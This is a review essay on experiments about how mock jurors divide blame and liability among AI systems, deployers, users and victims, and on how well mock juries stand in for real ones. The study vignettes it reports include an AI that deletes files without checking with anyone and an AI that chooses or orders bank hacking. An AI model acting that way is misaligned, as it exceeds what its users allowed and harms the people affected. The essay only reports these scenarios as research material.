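In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story (95% CI 30% to 43%). Participants assigned it fault in about 40% of answers about the manuscript and 37% about the deleted files, where the company's product had clearly contributed to the harm, compared with 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting files without checking with anyone, and assigned no separate fault to the company. Another gave the AI 35%, reasoning that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to. People who attributed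 more agency or feeling to the AI systems they used in daily life were barely more likely to assign fault to the AI.

The second round tested where the AI's share of the blame went. Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when that share ends up with the victim or user instead of the deployer. They measure leakage in two ways, which they illustrate with three participants who gave identical first-round answers about the manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

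Under the absolute definition, the deployer should take over the AI's entire 15%. The expected second-round shares are therefore 10% for the victim, 55% for the deployer and 35% for the user, and any increase in the victim's or user's share is leakage.

Under the proportional definition, the three remaining parties should keep the same shares relative to one another. Their first-round shares add up to 85%, so multiplying each by 100/85 gives 11.8%, 47.1% and 41.2%. Leakage is only the share that the victim or user gains beyond these figures.

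| | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A, round 2 | 10% | 55% | 35% | None | None |
| Participant B, round 2 | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 points | None |
| Participant C, round 2 | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 points | 17 points |

If each defendant owes only its own share and the editor has no money, the novelist collects $55,000 under participant A's answer, $47,000 under B's and $30,000 under C's. Participant C gave the deployer a smaller share than in the first round, although the only change was that the AI could no longer bear fault.

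Each record is one participant's answers on one story. Absolute leakage occurred in 71 (73%) of the 97 records in which the participant gave the AI some fault. The blame went only to the victim in 23 of those 71 records, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. Proportional leakage occurred in 26 of 95 records (27%). That calculation excludes two records in which the participant gave the AI all the fault, which left no shares to rescale.

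Most of the difference between 73% and 27% comes from people like participant B, who raised the victim's or user's share, but by no more than scaling up everyone's share proportionally would have. The absolute definition counts this as leakage because it assumes that a deployer should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, a legal position that the researchers did not present to participants. Scaling up is closer to what US courts usually do when one party cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite a California case, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which two parties with 10% and 40% of the fault ended up with 20% and 80% of the liability.

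The 73% figure therefore shows that people often do not assign the deployer all the fault they had assigned to its AI unless told to. The 27% figure is a better estimate of how often people actively shift fault towards the victim or user, but even that may be too high. No comparison group divided the fault among the same four parties twice, so some participants may have changed their minds on a second reading. A real juror would also never have assigned a share to the AI. A cleaner test would randomly give some people a form that lists the AI and others a form that does not.

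### Changing the fault to change the payout

Liability rules with a threshold give jurors a reason to adjust their findings, because a one-point difference in assigned fault can greatly change the payout. The third round tested whether people do this once they know the rule.

Nguyen and colleagues randomly assigned about a third of participants to learn only rules without a threshold. The others learned one of four rules with a threshold. The researchers then estimated how much each rule increased the proportion of answers on the side of the threshold that favours the victim:

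| Rule | Victim benefits if | Estimated increase | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Deployer has at least 1% of the fault | 0.6 points | −6.4 to 7.5 |
| Contributory negligence | Victim has 0% | 2.2 points | −2.3 to 6.6 |
| Modified comparative negligence, 50% bar | Victim has at most 49% | 4.7 points | −3.0 to 12.5 |
| Modified joint and several liability, 51% threshold | Deployer has at least 51% | 6.8 points | −1.3 to 14.9 |
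| All four combined | | 3.9 points | 0.3 to 7.6 |

None of the four effects is distinguishable from zero by itself, and the combined effect only barely is. Few answers crossed a threshold. Among people who learned a threshold rule, answers crossed it in 10 of 258 records, nine times in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, where the researchers assigned thresholds to the same stories but did not disclose them, answers crossed the threshold in 3 of 131 records.

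Participants who explained why their answers had crossed the threshold did not mention the rule or the money. One lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave nearly the same explanation as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had assured the user that the manuscript would be safe, although the story contained no such assurance.

The experiment may understate how real jurors would respond. By the third round, participants had already committed to an answer twice, and the survey showed them those answers. Their decisions also could not leave a real victim unpaid. In addition, many participants were far from the threshold. For contributory negligence, the researchers wanted records that gave the victim between 1% and 20% of the fault, so that a small change would restore the award, but only 23% of records did.

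Real verdicts do suggest a stronger response. Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, analysed jury findings from nearly 1,000 negligence suits. Juries were substantially less likely to find a plaintiff more than 50% negligent where such a finding could wipe out the award than where it would only reduce it. However, the cases were not randomly assigned to a rule. The juries may have been hearing different kinds of cases, because people who were largely at fault for their own injuries have little reason to sue where they would get nothing.

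Nguyen and colleagues use their findings to argue for joint and several liability when careless deployers and users of generative AI cause harm together. In participant C's version of the manuscript case, this rule would let the novelist collect $75,000 from the deployer instead of $30,000. The novelist would still lose $25,000 for being partly at fault, and the researchers acknowledge that the rule would not help when blame shifts only to the victim.

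They also argue that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault just to make a deployer pay. Their test had room to detect this, since 88% of the relevant records had given the deployer no fault in the second round. But the estimate is compatible with a rise of 7.5 points, and each finding of fault could leave the deployer paying the entire award. The stories left out whether the user could afford to pay, which gave participants less reason to look for fault in the company. They also came with short factual statements indicating that the deployer's product had not contributed to the harm, or that no evidence showed it had. At a trial, the two sides would probably dispute this.

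### Closer to a verdict form than to a trial

Answers are easier to interpret when researchers ask the question a juror would have to answer. A 17-point difference in the share of people who find a breach of duty has a fixed legal meaning, which a 17-point difference on a blame scale lacks. When people must divide fault into percentages that add up to 100, they can lower one party's share only by raising another's, a trade-off that Awad and Levine's separate ratings let them avoid. The leakage results show that researchers cannot convert ratings that include a machine into legal fault simply by leaving out the machine.

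A breach of duty is only part of a negligence claim. Bernstein and colleagues' participants did not decide whether finding the abnormality would have saved the patient or how much money the family should receive. A jury that thought the radiologist was careless could still reject the claim if it believed the patient would have died anyway.

Participants were also given the facts, while jurors have to work them out from testimony and documents that may conflict. Tobia and colleagues note that a real jury would normally hear one expert in favour of taking the AI's advice and another against it. If jurors tend to trust one kind of expert more, the effects could grow or disappear. The participants who judged the radiologist also didn't see a scan. Jurors who could see the bleed, with an expert pointing to it, might care much less whether an AI had flagged it.

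Some of these studies gave participants little legal instruction. In a follow-up by Bernstein's team on whether a radiologist should read a scan once or twice, participants got a short statement that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that others in the field ordinarily use, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues taught more law and made sure that participants understood it, but this differs from real trials in another way, because courts do not quiz jurors on their instructions or let those who struggle drop out. Everyone in Nguyen's study also had at least a bachelor's degree, unlike most American adults.

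Finally, participants answered alone, and individual opinions do not translate directly into verdicts. Suppose a court draws 12 jurors at random from Bernstein's participants. If 56.3% of the pool favours the plaintiff, as in the brain bleed story without AI, at least seven of the 12 jurors will initially favour the plaintiff in 56% of juries. If 72.9% favours the plaintiff, as when the AI found the bleed, the figure is 92%. If the initial majority always wins, a 17-point gap in individual opinions becomes a 36-point gap in verdicts. Discussion could instead shrink the gap, for example if one juror persuades the others that an AI's warning proves little about what a careful radiologist would have seen.

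## Experiments that vary how a person oversees the machine

The radiologists in those stories always made the final decision. Many automated systems give people much less control, and companies and regulators can choose how much. Several experiments vary the amount of control to see whom respondents blame when something goes wrong. An arrangement that attracts less blame does not necessarily hurt fewer people, so these results alone are not enough to choose a design.

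### Approving, stepping in and staying out

Engineers and lawyers commonly distinguish three arrangements. With the grocery chain's delivery robots, they would look like this:

- **Human in the loop.** The robot proposes a route and waits until an employee approves it.
- **Human on the loop.** The robot sets off by itself, while an employee watches by video and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop.** The robot drives, and nobody is in a position to intervene.

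Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person in the loop to a gate, because the machine cannot act until the person approves, and a person on the loop to a switch, because the machine carries on unless the person intervenes. The two designs can differ by one line on a screen. A robot that asks for approval before it leaves has a person in the loop, while a robot that will leave in ten seconds unless somebody cancels has a person on the loop. Employees who approve without looking are still in the loop, because the robot cannot leave without their approval.

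Neither position guarantees useful oversight. Baum and Laux argue that the person also needs the ability, information and authority to intervene effectively. An employee with one stop button and forty video feeds is on the loop for all forty robots, but can probably do little to protect a cyclist from any one of them.

### Blame for the nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators protect automated systems much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had little real control, which protects the technology's reputation.

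Elish bases the argument on accidents and their news coverage. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, partly because the control room displayed misleading information about the water. Headlines blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. American coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. After the Uber crash in 2018, the local police chief said the company was probably not at fault and the backup driver might face charges. Investigators later described software failures too.

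The pattern has exceptions. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that by the time the public heard of it, months of inquiry had traced the problem to the manufacturer, and that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction. She writes about public perception rather than legal liability. Because she chose the accidents to illustrate the idea, they cannot show how common moral crumple zones are.

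Experiments can test part of Elish's claim, but finding that people blame the human more than the machine isn't enough. In Awad and Levine's missed interventions, for example, the human really had failed to prevent the death. A better test reduces the person's control and checks whether the blame falls too. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) came close to this in the experiment with licensed drivers described earlier. Participants blamed distracted drivers more, even though those drivers were less able to prevent the crash. This fits Elish's claim, although some participants may have been blaming the drivers for getting distracted.

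Participants whose written reasons mentioned the manufacturer's shortcomings, including the car's design, tended to hold the manufacturer more responsible and the driver less. This suggests that blame can shift from the driver to the manufacturer. But Beckers and colleagues did not vary how well the car was designed, so they could not test whether describing a design fault would have shifted blame.

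### A triage nurse with more or less control

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments, with 780 participants in total, that varied the oversight arrangement and the quality of the system. In the stories, a hospital's AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low priority, and the patient dies. Participants judged the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

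In the first experiment, 260 people each read about one of the three arrangements. They rated every party nearly the same whether the nurse was in the loop or on it. When she was out of the loop, her rating differed from those in the other two arrangements by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, and was presumably lower. The IT staff's and the board's ratings each differed from those in the other two arrangements by more than 0.73 standard deviations. The AI's rating was about the same in all three.

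With about 87 people per arrangement, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between a nurse who had to approve the decision and one who could only step in. But even that difference would be small compared with the effect of removing her from the loop. Regulators and scholars attach much more importance to the distinction than these participants did. The result fits Arnestad and colleagues' finding that people blame someone for merely having had the option to take control.

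The second experiment, with 520 people, used a philosophical test of meaningful human control. A system passes if it responds to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and if its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands its abilities, limits and likely effects. Participants blamed the IT staff and the board more when the system failed the test, but there was no detectable difference in how much they blamed the nurse. Both effects were modest, explaining about 2% (IT staff) and 3% (board) of the variation in blame that the arrangements had left unexplained.

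This supports only half of Elish's idea. Participants still blamed the designers and managers, but they did not blame the nurse any less for having to work with a bad system. Together with Beckers and colleagues' result, this suggests that blame depends more on whether someone has the job of overseeing the machine than on how well that person could do it.

If a nominal overseer also draws blame away from the board, a hospital has a reason to appoint one even when she can't prevent many errors. The hospital may benefit less financially, because an employer usually has to pay for its employees' negligence at work.

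### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

People can also control a machine by giving it instructions beforehand. Baum and Laux suggest that this may be the only workable kind of oversight for some AI agents, which can act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to check each step.

The closest evidence comes from Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking stories, which varied whether the human or the AI chose the goal and the means. In a later experiment, they swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a person carried them out. The average blame ratings, out of 100, were:

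| Story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to hack banks | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders a person to hack banks | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses to hack | 94 | 25 |

In Carro and Lagnado's stories about a human and an AI, when one party asked the other only for money, the party that chose the crime got most of the blame. When one party ordered the crime, people blamed the human more, whether the human had given the order or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as bound by its instructions and a human as free to refuse. In Tobia and colleagues' medical stories, by contrast, following an AI's advice helped the doctor. But the doctor was choosing a dose of chemotherapy, which is a matter of judgment in a way that robbing a bank is not.

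The samples were small, with a little over fifty readers for each of the first three stories and about eighty for each of the last two. They were large enough to establish the 26-point rise in the AI's blame when it chose the means, but too small to show that choosing the goal as well adds nothing. A true difference of up to about nine points in either direction could easily have produced the ratings of 74 and 73. The researchers recruited readers for the role-swapped stories separately, and these readers were on average about seven years older than the earlier group. Comparisons between the original and swapped stories are therefore less reliable than comparisons between the human and the AI within one story.

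Another experiment added a developer who had skipped security tests, and a user who left the AI unsupervised. Despite the lack of supervision, the user's blame ratings were lower than in the story without a developer, while the AI's hardly changed. The triage nurse was not blamed less when the system was badly designed, but every version of her story mentioned the designers. How much blame the person closest to the AI gets may therefore depend partly on whether the story mentions people further away, such as developers.

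None of these stories includes a user who set sensible limits that the AI then broke. A company deciding how much authority to give its agents would learn more from that case than from one in which the user orders a robbery.

### One reading or two

Bernstein's team used the missed brain bleed case again in a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, describes a patient with sudden neurological symptoms who needs a CT scan before receiving a blood thinner. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleed. The patient gets the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

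The researchers randomly assigned 282 people to one of two versions:

| Workflow | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Single read: the radiologist reads the scan once, after seeing the AI's result | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
| Double read: the radiologist reads it without the AI, then again with the AI's result | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

The gap is 22 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. The experiment changes when the radiologist sees the AI's answer. It does not compare more human control with less, because the radiologist is in the loop in both versions. As in the 2025 experiment, participants only read a text online and did not deliberate.

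AJMC reports that the double-read result is nearly the same as when the radiologist used no AI, but the no-AI figure of 56.3% comes from the 2025 experiment. The 2026 experiment had no version without AI, so nobody was randomly assigned between the two conditions. The comparison still has some value because the single-read result of 74.7% is close to the 72.9% in the similar 2025 version, which suggests that the two groups judged alike. But even if all the participants had belonged to one experiment, the margin of error would run from about 15 points below the no-AI figure to 8 points above it. Double reading may therefore cancel the penalty for contradicting a correct AI or remove only part of it.

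Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study did not examine why the workflow mattered. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single read as passive deference to the machine. Deference is an odd explanation, since the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. Participants may have credited the radiologist for the extra effort or for forming an independent opinion first. They may also have inferred that a bleed missed on two readings was hard to see.

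These explanations lead to different advice. If effort matters, a radiologist could look twice with the AI's result on the screen both times. If independence matters, the software has to hide the result until the radiologist has recorded an opinion. A third version of the story, in which the radiologist reads the scan twice after seeing the AI's result, would help separate the two explanations. The effect might be weaker in court, because the patient's lawyer could tell the jury that the radiologist had two chances and a warning and still missed the bleed.

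### Less blame without fewer errors

Suppose radiologists miss 100 bleeds that the AI flagged, every patient sues, and the verdicts match those in the experiment. About 75 patients win if the radiologists used single reads, compared with about 53 if they used double reads. If the second reading catches none of the bleeds, the same 100 people have brain damage, but 22 fewer receive compensation. Radiologists using double reads could miss 141 bleeds before losing as many cases as they would over 100 with single reads. A hospital that looked only at its verdicts would then consider the two workflows equal, even though 41 more patients were injured with double reads.

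Bernstein and colleagues expect patients to benefit when radiologists read the scan first without the AI. According to AuntMinnie, they reason that this prevents radiologists from anchoring on the AI's answer, "thereby presumably increasing diagnostic accuracy". Their experiment could not test this, because the radiologist misses the bleed in both versions.

Grayson Baird, a co-author, told Penn State that the legal risk of contradicting AI discourages radiologists from doing so, which leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. A workflow that made disagreement legally safer might spare patients some of those tests, but only if radiologists knew about the legal advantage and acted on it. They might also become more likely to dismiss correct warnings.

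In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, and measured both how well they performed and how responsible they felt. Depending on the group, a simulated AI permitted all six possible actions or only four, two or one of them. The correct action was always available in the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth every action led to a crash. People with only one permitted action made better decisions than the other groups but felt less responsible for the crash. Cutting the choice from six actions to four or two had no detectable effect on either measure.

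These participants rated their own responsibility, and outsiders might judge them differently. They also performed better only because the AI had already made the right decision for them. Still, the experiment shows why responsibility is a poor measure of safety. The safest design left the overseer almost nothing to decide, and it would have been the most dangerous if the AI had chosen badly.

### What is known about accuracy

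An independent first reading should help most when the AI is wrong. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes a study in which radiologists read 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed something. In those 14 cases, radiologists working without AI had 32% higher sensitivity (the share of real abnormalities a reader finds) than those using it. The study did not test double reads, but it shows the kind of error they might prevent.

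A radiologist who has already reached a conclusion may be slower to accept the AI's help when the AI is right. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two workflows, using 19 veterinary radiologists and 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results from the start, while the other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them and could then revise it. For each X-ray, the radiologists decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present.

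| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Findings missed | 16% | 17% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

*Only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree.

The pattern fits the idea that an independent first reading protects against bad advice but also leads radiologists to reject some good advice. But the study was too small to detect modest differences, and the rate of missed findings could differ by several points in either direction. Radiologists who diagnosed first changed their minds in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Some were right not to change, since about half of the AI's flags were false alarms. Even so, mock jurors may be giving credit for a second look that rarely changes the diagnosis.

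A trial with 70 clinicians found a similarly small difference outside radiology. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, report diagnostic accuracy of 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave a second opinion. Clinicians using conventional resources reached 75%, so having the AI's help made more difference than the timing of its opinion.

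Larger bodies of research are mostly about other questions. In seven of the eight studies of AI-assisted lung scans in the systematic review *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, readers saw the AI's results during the reading rather than afterwards. The trained radiologists in these studies generally found more abnormalities with the AI's help but also raised more false alarms. Breast screening programmes have long used "double reading", but there the term normally means that two radiologists read the images independently and a further step settles disagreements, as *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* explains. Two people may catch mistakes that one person reading twice would miss.

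Bernstein said in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that comparing workflows properly requires several radiologists to read the same set of cases under each one. For the brain bleed, such a study would have to count missed bleeds and false alarms separately for scans the AI got right and scans it got wrong. It would also have to measure reading time, because a stroke patient may be waiting for treatment. Fogliato and colleagues found no increase in reading time with provisional diagnoses, but Bernstein expects double reads to take longer.

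The separate counts matter because the better workflow can depend on how often the AI misses bleeds. Suppose that with single reads, radiologists miss 5% of the bleeds the AI finds and 60% of those it misses, and that with double reads they miss 10% and 40%. If the AI finds 90 of every 100 bleeds, double reads increase the number radiologists miss from 10.5 to 13. If it finds only 70, double reads reduce the number from 21.5 to 19. A hospital would therefore need to measure how often its AI misses bleeds before choosing a workflow, and again whenever the software changed.

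## How mock jurors compare with real juries and judges

In the stories about a missed brain bleed, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient when an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI. A lawyer or regulator could draw three conclusions about real trials from these figures: an AI's correct warning makes jurors harder on the radiologist (direction), the warning raises the share of jurors who side with the patient by about 17 percentage points (size), and patients win about 73% of trials in which an AI flagged the bleed (rate).

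Some of these claims can be wrong while others are right. If real jurors demanded more proof from patients, and this lowered both figures by 20 points, to 52.9% and 36.3%, the experiment would have overstated how often patients win, but the 17-point effect would still be correct. If real jurors instead cared half as much about the AI's warning after hearing two experts argue about the scan, the effect would shrink to about 8 points, and only the claim about its direction would still be correct.

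Mock jurors differ from real ones in who they are, how they learn about the case, whether they discuss it and whether their decision affects anyone. Researchers have mostly studied these differences one at a time.

### Students, other adults and trials on paper

In *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations* (1999), the psychologist Brian Bornstein counted 113 jury simulations in the first 20 years of the journal *Law and Human Behavior*. Students played the jurors in 65% of them, participants read about the trial in 55%, and only two simulations used live actors.

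Bornstein also collected 26 studies that compared students with other adults. The two groups' verdicts differed overall in five. Where they differed, students tended to be more lenient towards criminal defendants and more generous to people seeking compensation. In 24 of the 26 studies, researchers reported no significant difference in how other features of the case affected students and non-students. One of the two exceptions was a product liability case. Among non-students, members of racial minorities were more likely than White participants to hold the defendant liable, but students showed no such difference.

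Another 11 studies varied how the trial was presented, from written summaries to video and live trials. The presentation changed verdicts overall in three of them. More realistic presentations led to more convictions in two of those three and fewer in the other.

*Mock Juror Sampling Issues in Jury Simulation Research* (Bornstein, Golding and colleagues, 2017), a later meta-analysis of 53 studies with 17,716 participants, supports the finding about students. Students and non-students did not differ reliably in guilty verdicts or damages. Their civil liability judgments differed slightly, but the direction depended on whether participants gave a verdict or a rating. Only 13 of the studies concerned civil cases.

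This is good evidence that the direction of an effect rarely depends on whether students or other adults judge the case, but weaker evidence about verdict rates. With two groups of 100 people, verdict rates can differ by almost 14 percentage points without the difference being statistically significant, so a single study that finds no difference may have missed a large one. Most of these studies also compare one simulation with another, and a result that holds in both written and video simulations may still change in a week-long trial. The AI experiments mostly recruit from online panels, which have other problems.

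### When the decision affects somebody

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison or lose money because of their answer. The question of whether this matters is called consequentiality. Bornstein and McCabe (2005), in *Jurors of the Absurd?*, found only five jury studies that had tested it directly, and the results conflict:

| Case and year | Effect of believing that the decision was real | Group discussion |
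|---|---|---|
| Ten federal criminal trials, 1974 | Fewer convictions | Yes |
| Student accused of stealing an exam, 1977 | More convictions | No |
| Student accused of destroying university property, 1979 | No difference | Yes |
| Student accused of plagiarism, 1979 | No overall difference in penalties, but mitigating testimony reduced them only when participants thought their opinions might count | No |
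| Student accused of cheating, 1986 | More convictions, but only when the evidence was weak and participants controlled the punishment | No |

Some of the conflict probably comes from weak tests. At the federal trials, Diamond and Zeisel seated two extra juries in the courtroom and had them deliberate as the real jury did. One was chosen at random from the jury pool, and the other was made up of people the lawyers had rejected. The extra juries differed from the real ones in who served on them as well as in what was at stake. Because there were only ten trials, the researchers could report only a tendency.

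The four campus experiments relied on deception, which did not always work. In the plagiarism case, Suggs and Berman told some students that the head of a department wanted their advice. Only 30% of them had no doubt that the case was real, and 64% doubted that their opinions would affect the outcome. Wilson and Donnerstein did not report checking whether the deception worked in their stolen-exam study. Kerr and colleagues took more care with the property case. They had an accomplice in a coat and tie pose as co-chairman of a disciplinary committee, and another pose as a juror who was excused for having read about the case. Only seven of their 108 "actual" jurors indicated any suspicion or misunderstanding. This well-staged experiment found no difference between decisions presented as real and hypothetical ones, although it limited discussion to 45 minutes.

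The cases also gave people different reasons to fear a mistake, which could push verdicts either way. To see why, suppose a juror thinks a patient's claim against a radiologist has probability *p* of being justified. Let *a* be the harm of wrongly making the radiologist pay, and *b* the harm of wrongly leaving the patient with nothing. Finding for the patient has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*a*, and rejecting the claim has an expected harm of *pb*. A juror who wants to minimize expected harm therefore finds for the patient when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*).

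This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and it would stay at 50% if a real case made both ten times worse. But if a real case doubled only the harm of wrongly making the radiologist pay, the threshold would rise to 67%, and fewer patients would win.

MacCoun (2005), in *Comparing Legal Factfinders*, reasons similarly about criminal trials. Real consequences make it worse to convict an innocent person but also worse to acquit a guilty one, and he sees no particular reason to expect them to raise the stakes of one error more than the other. In some cases there may be a reason. Kaplan and Krupa, who ran the cheating study, suggested that their students judged more harshly because they had all taken the exam themselves. Jurors in a federal criminal trial have no such grievance, and their verdict may send someone to prison.

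None of the five studies concerned a civil claim, so they don't show whether real money changes how jurors divide fault between, say, a driver and a car maker. The plagiarism study is the most worrying for anyone who relies on simulations, because a researcher who ran only the hypothetical version would have concluded that mitigating testimony had no effect.

Studies outside the courtroom are no more consistent. Bornstein and McCabe describe gambling studies in which real stakes increased risk-taking, reduced it or left it about the same. In one of the better experiments, by Kühberger and colleagues, people made similar choices with real and imaginary payoffs, but the size of the payoff affected what they chose. But choosing between gambles with known odds has little in common with weighing testimony.

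People can make different moral choices in real situations than in imagined ones. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets told participants that a machine was about to give five mice a painful shock, and that pressing a button would redirect it to a single mouse. Of the people who only imagined the situation, 66% said they would press the button, while 84% of those who sat in front of live mice and believed in the shock pressed it, though the machine delivered no shocks. However, these participants were deciding what to do themselves, while a juror judges what somebody else did.

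### What discussion changes

Participants in the AI experiments answered alone, while real jurors talk until enough of them agree. Researchers can seldom observe these discussions. In 1955, a University of Chicago project recorded several federal juries. Devine and colleagues (2001) recount in *Jury Decision Making* that the resulting protest led the federal government and most states to ban access to the jury room, and that the project turned to mock juries.

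Devine and colleagues reviewed research on deliberating juries from 1955 to 1999. According to Bornstein and McCabe, they concluded that deliberation overturns the initial majority in about one trial in ten. At that rate, deliberation changes many verdicts, but jurors' individual opinions before discussion still usually predict which side will win.

The effect of discussion on a difference between two groups is harder to predict. Suppose that courts draw juries of 12 at random from the people who judged the brain bleed story with the AI's warning and from those who judged it without. Suppose also that the initial majority loses one time in ten and that evenly split juries go either way equally often. Patients would then win about 63% of trials without AI and 86% of trials in which the AI had flagged the bleed. The 17-point difference between individuals would become a 23-point difference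 between juries. It would be 36 points if every initial majority won and every evenly split jury rejected the claim. Discussion can therefore change the size of an effect a good deal while preserving its direction.

Deliberation affects dollar awards differently from punishment ratings. In *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members, all eligible for jury service. The juries considered punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than to compensate a victim. Discussion raised high ratings of how severely to punish and lowered low ones, but it generally raised dollar awards above what the median juror had wanted beforehand. In 27% of juries, the award matched or exceeded the highest amount any member had initially favoured.

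An experiment that collects only individual blame ratings would miss both this increase and juries that fail to agree. In one study in Bornstein's review, mock juries of students and of other adults convicted equally often when they reached a verdict, but the student juries deadlocked less often.

### How often judges and juries agree

A judge and jury in the same trial hear the same witnesses, so comparing their decisions avoids most of the problems of simulation. For *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel asked US judges who had presided over 3,576 criminal jury trials how they would have decided each case. The judge agreed with the jury in 78% of cases. In 19% the judge would have convicted a defendant whom the jury acquitted, and in 3% the reverse.

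Judges and juries agreed in about 78% of criminal trials, partly because both usually convicted. Judges would have convicted in 83% of the cases and juries did so in 67%, so even unrelated decisions would have matched 61% of the time. Judges and juries also agreed on liability in about 78% of civil trials, and when they disagreed, each favored the plaintiff almost equally often. The civil result is stronger evidence of agreement, since chance would have produced a match only about half the time.

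In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005) repeated part of the study with some 300 criminal trials from four places. Judges and juries agreed at essentially the same rate as in the original trials nearly 50 years earlier. The researchers found little sign that complicated evidence or law caused the disagreements. Instead, judges seemed to need less proof than juries to convict.

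These studies show how hard it is to predict how often juries will reach a given verdict. Kalven and Zeisel's judges had watched every trial and knew the law, yet their conviction rate was 16 points higher than the juries'. An experimenter who predicts verdicts from a one-page story should expect a larger error. A judge's verdict can't establish whether a jury's was correct, however, and the judges' verdicts in these studies were hypothetical, like those of mock jurors.

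The evidence is more encouraging on the direction of an effect. Bornstein describes a study in which 88 judges and 104 volunteers from a jury pool read the same summary of a product liability case. The two groups reached similar verdicts, and potentially biasing material influenced them to a similar extent.

Shadow juries, which watch a real trial from the courtroom, allow an even closer comparison. Lewis Ross's *Mock Juries, Real Trials* (2024) describes an Oxford project that sent them to 30 criminal trials in England. The shadow juries deliberated and reached their own verdicts, which differed from the real jury's in a quarter of cases.

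The lack of real consequences may have caused some of these disagreements, but two real juries would sometimes disagree too. If 85% of possible juries would reach one verdict in a case and 15% the other, two juries picked at random would disagree 25.5% of the time. The Oxford result could therefore occur even if shadow juries behaved exactly like real ones. To measure the effect of consequences, researchers would need to know how often two juries of the same kind disagree about the same trial.

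### Whether real jurors reason differently

MacCoun accepts that realism may change how strongly a piece of evidence affects the verdict. He argues, however, that no theory he knows of gives a good reason to expect real jurors to reason differently in kind. He considers three ways in which they might:

- Real jurors may try harder. In theories of persuasion, people who are not motivated to think rely more on superficial cues, such as a speaker's looks. But in mock-jury research, even people with little taste for careful thinking responded to the quality of the arguments.
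- Real jurors may be under more stress. Stress distorts decisions mainly when people lack time or see no acceptable option. Trials move slowly, and a real jury's options are no worse than a mock jury's.
- Real jurors may feel more accountable. People who must answer to an audience tend to move towards its opinion if they know it. But cases with one-sided evidence tend to settle, so jurors in the remaining cases seldom face an audience that agrees.

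Critics cite simulations that failed to match real verdicts. In *Logic of Simulation in Jury Research*, Bermant, McGuire and colleagues (1974) simulated an actual trial and varied how realistically they presented it. More realism changed the mock jurors' decisions, and the most common verdict in the most realistic version differed from the real jury's. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), a death penalty case, the US Supreme Court discounted several jury studies partly because the participants were not sworn jurors deciding the fate of an actual defendant.

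A mismatch with one real verdict is weak evidence against simulations, because the real jury may have been unusual. If 60% of real juries would convict on certain evidence, even a perfect simulation that predicted conviction would miss the actual verdict 40% of the time. Bermant and colleagues' other result is stronger evidence against simulations, because if verdicts depend on how realistically researchers present a trial, the conviction rate from a written story may not match the rate in court.

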